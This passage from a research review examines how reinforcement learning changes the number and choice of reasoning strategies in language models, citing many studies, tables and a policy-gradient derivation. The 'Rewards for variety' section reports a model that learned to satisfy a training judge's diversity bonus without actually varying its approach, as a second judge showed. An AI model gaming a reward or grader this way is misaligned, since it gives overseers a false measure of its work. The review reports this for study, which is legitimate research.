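Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a simple rule-based program to label each trace as forward or backward. Before reinforcement learning, the model with both strategies chose between them roughly at random. Within about 40 training updates, it was using forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems.

Accuracy kept rising well after that. Traces that used the suitable strategy but reached a wrong answer became steadily rarer, which means execution improved. The backward-only model improved in the same way, from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems, although it had only one strategy to use.

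Execution improved only when the practice problems were harder than the worked examples. Practice on short problems made both single-strategy models slightly worse on long ones. The same practice still raised the score of the model with both strategies from 47.0% to 60.0%, mostly because that model learned to reason forwards on evaluation problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that strategy selection contributed more than execution. The single-strategy models allow a rough check, if we assume that half the problems are of each kind and that a model with both strategies executes each one as well as the model that has only that one.

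| | Execution before practice on long problems | Execution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy chosen at random | 39.7% | 54.5% |
| Suitable strategy always chosen | 68.0% | 97.7% |

Better selection alone would add about 28 points and better execution alone about 15, but the two together would add 58, about 15 more than the sum of the separate gains. This is because getting better at backward reasoning helps less if the model uses it on only half of the inversion problems.

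Krishnamurthy and colleagues also made 75% or 90% of the practice problems evaluation problems. In both cases the model still became almost perfectly accurate, and the share of forward traces closely matched the share of evaluation problems. With the 90% mixture, the model still used backward reasoning where it worked, but someone who only counted traces would see forward reasoning take over and might conclude that the model had lost its other strategy. Siegler found that averaging children's solution times can mislead in the same way.

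A learner that tracked only the average success of each strategy, as in Rieskamp and Otto's SSL theory, would have settled on forward reasoning and scored about 90%. The model instead learned to choose a strategy based on the kind of problem. Children learning fractions do worse with skewed practice, but equal denominators also mislead them. In the model's practice problems, one kind was rare, but nothing made it look like the common one.

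Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that selection could also explain why backtracking became more common in DeepSeek-R1 during training, if backtracking suited many of its practice problems. Their experiment shows that this could happen, but they did not test it on DeepSeek-R1.

### Models that settled on one strategy

The results of earlier experiments look quite different. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions, two in different styles of code and one in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, the models wrote nearly all their solutions in one format, a shift that usually happened within the first pass through the questions.

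During reinforcement learning, the model usually converged on the format in which it had been most accurate, even if that format had started out less common. In one run, a model with 150 million weights began with 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in another, and it converged on the second, more accurate style. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of pretraining examples in the first style, the model converged on that style instead, even though it started with a similar mixture and was still more accurate in the other style. It ended up less accurate than the model in the first run.

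Larger models, with a billion weights, tended to prefer ordinary language. In one case they did so even though it was the rarest format at the start and one of the code styles was more accurate. Losing a format need not mean losing a way of solving problems, because a program and a paragraph can contain the same steps. But in a run that Zhao and colleagues followed closely, Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training, which suggests that the model had also lost some useful variety. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved some of the ordinary-language solutions, kept Pass@64 stable and gave similar accuracy on a single attempt.

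In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) found that the model converged on the most accurate strategy. The model's main task was to work out whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples showed a running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the model wrote long and short answers in about the same proportions as in the training examples. Its long answers were right, but it guessed when it answered briefly because learning to answer in a single step would have taken an enormous number of examples.

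One of the algorithms they tried trains the model only on its own correct answers. Out of 100 answers, all 25 long ones are correct and about half of the 75 short ones are correct by luck, so long answers make up 40% of the correct ones. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, long answers make up 57% of the correct ones in the next round and 73% in the round after that. GRPO also took the model from chance to perfect accuracy, with long answers throughout.

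Children's addition changes in the opposite direction, from counting to recall. The model did not learn from its long answers how to do without them, and the reward did not penalize length. The model also had to be able to use the long strategy before reinforcement learning began. When Tsilivis and colleagues pretrained models to multiply seven-digit numbers with working shown in only 10% of examples, the models never learned the long method, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

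### Why the results differ

The results probably disagree mostly because the problems differed. In the bit-counting task, the long strategy was better on every problem, so using it every time was the adaptive choice. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, each strategy was much better on one kind of problem, and the wording showed which kind it was. A model that used a single strategy would have failed on nearly half the problems. The word problems in *Echo Chamber* did not come in kinds that clearly suited different formats, so there was little reward for keeping more than one. That explains why the models converged, but not why one of them converged on the less accurate format.

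The experiments also differed in model size, pretraining, algorithm and the strength of the penalty for drift, so problem design may not be the whole explanation. Even in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, good strategy selection depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the model with both strategies ended with a reward of 51% to 54% in three of four configurations, compared with about 97% at the usual rate. The paper reports only the final rewards for these runs, but a model that had collapsed onto one strategy would get a similar score.

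A more direct test would keep the model and algorithm the same and vary only how much better each strategy is on its own kind of problem. If the explanation above is right, the model should keep both strategies when the gap is large and be more likely to lose one as the gap shrinks. (The mathematics of why rewards have these effects is a separate matter.)

The clearest evidence for this kind of routing comes from an experiment with one small model, two strategies that researchers wrote by hand, and an artificial task, with three training runs for each version. It shows that a reward for correct answers can be enough to teach a model which of two known strategies to use. The result held with arithmetic modulo 13 and with problems of up to 15 operations, but these are close variations on the same task. It is rarely clear which method an ordinary mathematics problem needs, and a poor method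 often works some of the time, so the number of strategies models use after training on such problems has to be measured separately.

### Teaching more strategies first

If reinforcement learning can select only from what a model already knows, teaching the model more strategies beforehand should help. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a three-billion-weight Llama model. The researchers took their strategies from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, which recommends approaches such as working backwards and splitting a problem into simpler ones. The model attempted each of about 7,000 grade-school problems using up to 64 approaches. For each approach, the researchers kept a correct solution that followed it well, and they fine-tuned the model on these solutions before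 reinforcement learning.

They then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. The model that learned 16 approaches per question before reinforcement learning had an average Pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, of 48.09%. A model that went straight to reinforcement learning averaged 44.21%. The average before any extra training was 46.30%, so reinforcement learning alone lowered Pass@64, while learning varied solutions first raised it above the starting level. Learning 64 approaches did no better than learning 16. RRV and colleagues suspect this is because GRPO sampled only 16 answers per question, too few to compare all 64 approaches.

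Another comparison tested whether the model simply benefited from more examples. One version learned 16 approaches to each of 463 questions, and another learned one solution to each of 7,408 questions, so both had the same number of examples. After reinforcement learning, the first version did about 7% better in relative terms. This is close to the test of strategy variety that is hard to run with children, though the number of questions also differed. Selecting solutions that followed a named approach may also have improved their quality as well as their variety.

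Models first trained on varied solutions with wrong answers did worse on all six sets than models that went straight to reinforcement learning. This fits the low accuracy of the German third graders who used a broad mixture of strategies.

Reinforcement learning also seemed to make the model combine approaches. Another language model judged the traces, and the share it classified as containing more than one approach rose from 23.3% (7 traces) to 56.7% (17 traces). But the sample was small, with only one trace for each problem in a 30-problem competition.

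A model trained on several solutions to each question may not keep them separate. In *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions, each with four reasoning traces written by several stronger models. They started each trace with one of six tags, hoping each tag would come to trigger a different way of reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the tags all led to much the same reasoning.

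Their alternative, set supervised fine-tuning, first checks how well the model predicts each trace after each tag. It then finds the pairing of traces and tags with the best overall fit, without using a tag twice for the same question, and trains on those pairs. If a tag already leads the model towards one style of reasoning, it tends to get more traces in that style, so the tags come to produce increasingly different styles.

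| Training on the same four traces per question | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2025, single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.23% | 51.96% |
| Set fine-tuning with random pairing | 61.77% | 55.10% |
| Set fine-tuning with best pairing | 64.06% | 58.13% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 58.85% | 52.40% |
| Set fine-tuning with best pairing, then reinforcement learning on the choice of tag | 64.22% | 58.80% |

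Set fine-tuning scored about six points higher than ordinary fine-tuning in both years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Roughly half of that gain also appeared when the pairing was random and the tags had no distinct effects, so only the other half can be credited to keeping the styles apart. Jia and colleagues then trained selection directly, using ten updates of reinforcement learning to teach the model which tag to choose for each question. This added less than a point in either year of AIME, but about three points on a programming test.

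The gain may be small because no style was much better than the others on particular questions. The main measured differences between the styles were in length and accuracy, and a longer trace may follow the same strategy as a shorter one.

### Whether reinforcement learning can build new strategies

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment, no new strategy appeared. The forward-only model stayed near chance on inversion problems, even though discovering backward reasoning would have helped it a great deal. The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to chain together problems it could already solve, using the answer to one as a number in the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five parts when the worked examples included two-part chains, but did not improve it when they were left out.

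In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They first taught a model what each of a set of functions does to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to apply one function to the output of another, but reinforcement learning on simple combinations did, and the model could then solve more complex ones. They report that ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) provides supporting results from a one-billion-weight Llama model. On a test where memorized patterns were of little help, a model that had learned the separate skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning scored 36.93%, compared with 10.46% for a model that had only imitated combined solutions.

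There is more agreement that practising skills separately is not enough to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical skills, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but the models nearly always failed when a problem needed two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

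The results conflict on whether a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning without first seeing worked examples of combinations. This may be because the first practice problems differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues used simple combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues used chains of at least three parts. If a model almost never solves a chain, GRPO has little good reasoning to reinforce. It also rewards lucky guesses, which are right one time in eleven in arithmetic modulo 11.

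*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much a model's starting point can matter. On chains of four string functions, a model trained only by reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Other models first imitated solutions to combined problems, and reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy from about 40% to 50% with one set of functions and from about 48% to 61% with another. Researchers could test whether difficulty explains the conflict by giving Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model two-part chains during reinforcement learning instead of in its worked examples.

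*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure. The model in the study shortened strings of letters using replacement rules, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". Pretraining had taught it only single replacements, and many of the later problems were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the 256-token limit. During reinforcement learning, the model began to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

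Merging steps is similar to a child dropping the repeated counting from the sum strategy. The token limit had an effect rather like that of the problem 24 + 3, since it made the old method too long to be practical. But merged steps became common only if pretraining had included runs of several shortening steps in a row. The same number of shortening steps scattered among other moves was not enough.

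Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar behaviour in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logical expressions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each. Before this training, it had rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine problems, it also correctly used one shortcut that it had never seen demonstrated and that its training problems had never required.

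These merged steps are new to the model, but they are built from steps it had already learned. More radically new strategies seem harder to learn. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained on programming tasks could combine skills they had learned separately, but scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. Backward reasoning may have been that different for the forward-only model, which would have had to learn to undo operations, not just merge them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained that model for just 500 to 1,000 updates, while merged steps in the letter-replacement task started to spread only after about 5,000.

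## How many strategies trained models use

Krishnamurthy and colleagues could count strategies with a simple program because they had planted only two. A model trained on ordinary problems may use many more, so counting them requires judging which answers follow the same strategy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used another language model to make these judgments. They compared a 14-billion-weight Qwen base model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model answered 240 questions from tests of mathematics, programming and science, 16 times per question.

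The labelling model first described the main strategy in each answer. It then grouped the descriptions for each question, without seeing which model had written an answer or whether it was right. Two answers belonged together if they set up the problem in the same way and relied on the same main idea, even if one worked by hand and the other wrote code. Wrong answers counted if they showed a recognizable method. A second language model checked the labels, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare them with human judgements.

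The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained one (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). It fell on all six tests, with the largest drops on the programming ones. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. Six compared every pair of numbers, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

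This narrowing can be adaptive, since comparing every pair takes too long on a long list. The trained model still used between two and three strategies per question on average, so it was far from collapsing to one.

### Strategies missing from a sample

In 487 of its 3,840 answers (12.7%), the trained model also used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one question about finding two patterns close together in a text, the base model compared the positions pair by pair in all 16 answers, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its answers.

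The base model may already have used these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its answers to a question, there is a 44% chance (0.95^16) that none of 16 answers shows it. For a strategy it uses 1% of the time, the chance is 85%.

A base model could even appear to use new strategies when compared with itself. Suppose it uses one strategy on 60% of attempts, another on 25% and three more on 5% each. If it produced two batches of 16 answers, on average about 7% of the answers in the second would follow a strategy missing from the first. A second batch from the real base model would show how much of the 12.7% arises this way.

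In the pattern-matching example, the change is too large to be an accident of sampling, so the trained model almost certainly uses binary search more often than the base model on this question. The base model may still use it occasionally, since even a strategy it used 17% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers.

### What the base model can solve with more attempts

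Giving a base model more attempts at each problem gives a better idea of what it can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (Pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell steadily. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

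The researchers checked whether lucky guesses explained the base models' success by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had solved 25 such questions, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model had done so for 23 out of 25. In a further test, the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which supports the claim that it could already produce them, but this test covered only two problems.

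Cheng and colleagues took 1,024 samples per question and found changes in both directions. The table shows some of their results for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
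| MATH500, Qwen | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The AIME results are fragile. Each year's test has only 30 questions, and Qwen's fall on the 2024 test comes from two of them. The base model had solved one of these three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The rise on the 2025 test also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once.

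The gains on BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving boxes to their targets, are more convincing. On one puzzle, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards. The base model might still have solved it eventually, because 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%. But going from below 0.3% to 73% is, for practical purposes, a new ability. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore common, particularly in mathematics, but not universal.

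A rise or fall in Pass@1024 doesn't show that a model has gained or lost a strategy altogether. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that using existing strategies more or less often is enough to move the score in either direction. Reading the solutions makes the scores more informative. In one programming problem, the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first to avoid comparing every pair. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 of the model's programs were wrong and ran out of time. The trained model had apparently almost stopped using an efficient method on this problem, although its single-attempt accuracy on the whole test had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%.

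### Effects on other tasks

Training on mathematics also changed the models' scores on other tasks. Qwen's score rose from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning test and from 11.8% to 53.6% on questions about a passage of text. Its scores fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on using software tools, from 66.2% to 59.6% on following instructions, and from 35.8% to 29.1% on spotting false statements. Gemma trained on the same problems, but its tool-use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6% and its planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0%.

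Cheng and colleagues suggest that training strengthens strategies that suit some of the other tasks and crowds out strategies that others need. Their examples support this only loosely. In one tool-use question, the base model requested facts about axolotls with a single correct command. The trained model wrote the same command but then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong. This could reflect a habit of writing too much rather than a change of strategy. The scores show that training affects performance beyond mathematics, but they don't show how the models solved the problems.

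### Telling approaches from wording

Cheng and colleagues relied on a language model to recognize strategies. Measuring how similar the texts are takes less computation. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 answers to each problem and grouped those that shared many of the same sequences of characters. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of groups of wrong answers from 97.1 to 41.1 in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Some of that drop was inevitable, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers. But the average number of groups of correct answers also fell, from 4.4 to 2.3, even though reinforcement learning generally increases the number of correct answers.

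A version of the model trained instead to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1 had 14.4 groups of correct answers. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that imitation teaches new solution strategies, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can extend the range of problems a model solves. However, two answers with little text in common may use the same method, so some of the extra groups may reflect only new wording.

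Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested how serious this problem is. They defined two correct solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three ways:

- the mathematical tools they use, such as algebra or geometry;
- how they set up the problem, for example by substituting directly or by defining an extra function;
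- the point of view they take, for example whether they describe a shape with coordinates or reason about it directly.

People with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of solutions, with two people labelling each pair. They agreed on 64 pairs (80%), and Lee and colleagues settled the other 16. A language model acting as judge matched the final labels on 85% of all pairs. It did much better on the clear cases, disagreeing on only two of the 64 pairs, so it must have matched the researchers' decision on only about six of the 16 disputed ones. The boundary between one approach and another is partly a matter of opinion, so these counts are better for comparing models than for establishing how many approaches a model really has.

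Measures of wording did much worse. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the same conditions and present the answer in the same way. Small changes in notation can also make two solutions with the same approach look very different. When Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, the rewritten versions often scored as less similar than solutions that used different approaches.

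They then chose problems with at least three workable approaches and used the judge to count the different approaches in 16 correct solutions to each. GRPO reduced the average number of approaches from 2.302 to 1.786 in a three-billion-weight Qwen model and from 1.956 to 1.761 in a seven-billion-weight one. Differences in accuracy cannot explain the fall, because the number of correct solutions was always 16.

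| Study | What the researchers counted | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 14 billion weights | Strategies in up to 16 answers, right or wrong | 3.24 | 2.66 |
| Lee and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Approaches in 16 correct answers | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Lee and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Approaches in 16 correct answers | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Matsutani and colleagues, 1.5 billion weights | Groups of similarly worded correct answers in 256 attempts at AIME 2025 problems | 4.4 | 2.3 |

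The numbers depend on each study's definitions and problems, so they don't show that Cheng and colleagues' model has a larger repertoire than the others. The results of all three studies still point in the same direction, and two of the studies looked at more than differences in wording. These models are small by current standards, and the strongest models may behave differently.

### Rewards for variety

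Some training methods give the model an extra reward for varied answers. Lee and colleagues tested three, which reward differences in meaning (measured from numerical summaries of the solutions), differences in wording, and the use of different equations. The seven-billion-weight model used fewer approaches with each of these methods than with GRPO alone (between 1.508 and 1.573, compared with 1.761). The smaller model used slightly more approaches with two of them than with GRPO alone, but none brought it close to the base model's 2.302.

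These rewards failed because a model can earn them without changing its approach. Someone who solves 3 + 9 by decomposition could write "9 + 1 + 2" or "take 1 from the 3 to make 10, then add the 2 left over". Both describe the same steps. In the method that rewarded varied wording, 80.6% of the gain in variety late in training came from solutions that shared an approach.

The obvious remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues had a second language model, the training judge, group correct solutions by approach during training. In one version, each solution in a group of *n* earned a bonus of 1/√*n*. Eight solutions with the same approach would earn a total of 2.83, while eight split evenly between two approaches would earn 4, so a model should gain by using more approaches.

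The bonus didn't work. The original judge, which wasn't used in training, counted an average of 2.302 approaches before training and 1.426 after, fewer than with GRPO alone. The training judge's average fell less, from 2.031 to 1.657, so it went from being the stricter judge to the more lenient one. With another version of the bonus, the training judge counted more approaches than with GRPO alone (1.786 compared with 1.702), while the original judge counted fewer (1.499 compared with 1.786). The model had learned to write solutions that the training judge counted as different approaches but the original judge did not.

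Losing approaches makes a model less likely to solve a problem in several attempts. Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions that were equal in size and in expected accuracy per solution, and the sets that covered more approaches were more likely to include a right answer. They also found that looking for alternatives helped mainly on problems where the model could carry them out.

### Inconsistent answers from the strongest models

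None of these studies counted the strategies of the strongest current models, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently such models answer easy questions. The test has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions, the average fell to 85.8%.

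Kelly and colleagues scored answers, not methods, so their results don't show whether models switch strategies, as a child does who counts one day and recalls the answer the next. A single unreliable strategy could produce the same results. A model that always used one method and slipped on 3% of attempts would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and many of these may be misread pictures, not poor choices of method. The test also uses questions built from ones that some model had already got wrong. Consistent answers don't reveal the strategy either, since a child who always answers 12 to 3 + 9 may be counting on some days and recalling on others.

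### Whether models fit strategies to problems

Children's variety of strategies is useful because they mostly recall the answers to easy sums and solve hard ones by counting. The best evidence of something similar in models comes from Hu, Roshan and Varma's *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026). They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models the results of several trials, each showing which of up to 16 variables were on and whether an outcome had occurred. The models had to find the two variables that determined the outcome under a known rule. One strategy is to test each pair of variables against all the trials. The other, elimination, is to go through the trials and cross out whatever does not fit.

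With three variables there are only three pairs to test, and the models mostly tested them one by one. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs, and the models used elimination much more often. Their choice of strategy also depended on the rule. Suppose eight of 16 variables were on in a trial where the outcome occurred. If the rule is that both variables must be on, the other eight are ruled out, leaving 28 pairs. If exactly one must be on (a rule called XOR), 64 pairs remain and no variable is ruled out, so there is much more to keep track of. Under XOR and its opposite, the DeepSeek models used elimination less often, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all.

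This looks adaptive, but it is unclear how much the models gained from it. The reasoning models were almost always right whatever the rule, so choosing well may have shortened their responses more than it reduced their errors. The choice/no-choice method has children use each strategy on the same problems. Hu, Roshan and Varma did not do this with the models, so they could not tell which strategy worked better for each one. Training for reasoning may not have caused the pattern, because versions of the models without that training shifted in the same direction.

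*Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. It found that the strategies used by a system combining ordinary language with code were more similar within a type of task than between types. For instance, the system used exhaustive search in about 80% of its attempts at logic puzzles. Differences between types of task are little evidence of whether a model can choose between two methods for similar problems.

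Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, came closer to a choice/no-choice experiment. They gave models puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and either left the strategy open or asked for one of four. When free to choose, Microsoft's Phi-4 model made an assumption and followed its consequences in 88% of the answers they examined. It used each of the other strategies in 12% to 17%, and some answers used more than one. It solved 47.2% of puzzles when free to choose and 45.1% to 49.0% when told which strategy to use, so choosing for itself gave it no clear advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the model did not always follow instructions. When asked to use one of the strategies, it did so in only 55% of the answers they checked.

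At least one of the four instructions led to a right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the score of an ideal chooser, but part of the gain comes from having four tries. If every puzzle were equally hard, four independent tries, each with a 47.2% chance of success, would produce at least one right answer 92% of the time. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Comparing this score with the score from four tries using the same instruction would show how much of the gain depends on strategy.

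Other work also suggests that models are worse at choosing strategies than at carrying them out. According to *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), models can follow a successful reasoning structure when given one but rarely choose the right one on their own. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that how often a strategy appears in solutions does not reliably predict whether a model can use it successfully.

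Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to choose between forward and backward reasoning by practising with a reward on problems where the wrong choice nearly always failed, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only the instructions. So models can learn to fit strategies to problems, but they don't reliably do so on problems where they haven't had that kind of practice.

### Whether the change is gradual

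In children's addition, the shares of different strategies rise and fall over many sessions. Cheng and colleagues compared a model before training with the same model after 200 updates, so their results show that its strategies changed but not whether they changed gradually. Yue and colleagues found that Pass@256 fell steadily during training, which is better evidence of gradual change. However, an average over many questions can fall smoothly even if the model abandons a strategy suddenly on each question, at a different point in training.

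Some changes are fast, like the early switch to suitable strategies in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, and some abilities also appear abruptly in pretraining. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. This happened after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as the models formed a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are different enough that this finding may not apply to strategy choice.

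In a microgenetic study of a model, researchers would save copies of it throughout reinforcement learning, sample many answers to the same questions from each copy, and label the strategy used in each answer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* proposes tracing the development of reasoning this way and cites Siegler's work with children as a precedent. Without such a study on ordinary problems, it is too early to say that models go through overlapping waves.

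### Whether a trace shows the method used

All these counts treat the written solution as evidence of how the model reached its answer, but a trace might justify an answer reached in some other way. Yue and colleagues read traces and found some correct answers without valid reasoning. Among the hardest questions they checked on AIME 2024, the trained model answered six correctly but had a valid solution to only four. Their check does not establish that the valid solutions produced the answers.

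When Hu, Roshan and Varma told a DeepSeek model to give only its answer, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of variables grew. This is some evidence that the model needed to write out its steps to solve the larger problems, though it could still have skipped some steps or taken some that it did not write down.

Programs are easier to check because the code carries out the method. If a program compares every pair of numbers, doubling the length of the list will make it take about four times as long. A researcher can time this, much as researchers use children's solution times to test their reports of how they solved a problem. Labels for programming answers are therefore more trustworthy as descriptions of how the final program solves the problem, though not of how the model came up with it.

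For mathematics, a researcher could change a number halfway through a trace and let the model continue. If the answer changed as it should under the written method, the model would probably be using that step. Cheng and colleagues also labeled each answer only with its main strategy, so their counts leave out any switches within a trace.

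## The mathematics of why reward narrows or sorts strategies

After reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, models tend to use fewer strategies per question. But the model in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment kept two strategies and learned to use each where it worked. If we treat a strategy as a single choice made at the start of an answer, a simple equation for how rewards change the probability of that choice can produce both results.

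### From reward to choice

Suppose a model has a score $s_i$ for each strategy and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which UMA also uses to choose between rules:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If strategy *i* succeeds at a rate $r_i$, the average reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, change each score in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise *J*.

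1. Raising $s_i$ by a tiny amount ε raises $p_i$ by $\varepsilon p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ by $\varepsilon p_i p_j$.
2. The average reward therefore changes by $\varepsilon\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j\,]$.
3. Taking out the common factor $p_i$ leaves $\varepsilon p_i (r_i - J)$.

So each score changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Training makes a strategy more common if it earns more reward than the model's current average. This happens faster when the model already uses the strategy often, because the model learns about a strategy only from attempts that use it.

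### The better strategy takes over

If two strategies succeed 90% and 60% of the time and each is used on half of attempts, the average success rate is 75%. The better strategy's score then rises at 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.075, and the other's falls at the same rate. The gap between the scores keeps growing as long as the model uses both strategies, and the better one's share of attempts approaches 100%.

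| Training time (arbitrary units) | Share of the better strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 22 | 90% | 87% |
| 180 | 99% | 89.7% |

A learner that chose strategies in proportion to their success rates, as in Siegler's simulations, would settle at using the two strategies 60% and 40% of the time (0.9 and 0.6 out of 1.5), with an accuracy of 78%. Under the policy gradient, success determines how fast a strategy's share changes rather than the share itself, so the better strategy's share keeps growing even when its advantage is small.

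*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows how to get the proportional result from a policy gradient. Each reward is divided by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which cancels the advantage of being common. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the shares then settle at 60/40. The paper also describes the ratio between two outcomes as growing exponentially under ordinary training, but it grows more slowly under the rule above. In the table, the ratio goes from 1 to 9 in 22 units and then takes another 158 to reach 99.

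A good strategy that starts out rare also spreads slowly. If the model starts out using the 90% strategy on only 1% of attempts, it needs 180 units to reach half. A third strategy can cause further delay. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) gives an example in which the best strategy starts at 5%, the second best at 70% and a poor one at 25%. With invented success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.61. The best strategy's score rises at 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.0145, while the second best's rises at 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.063. The second-best strategy pulls further ahead until the model's average gets close to 0.7, and the best one catches up only after that.

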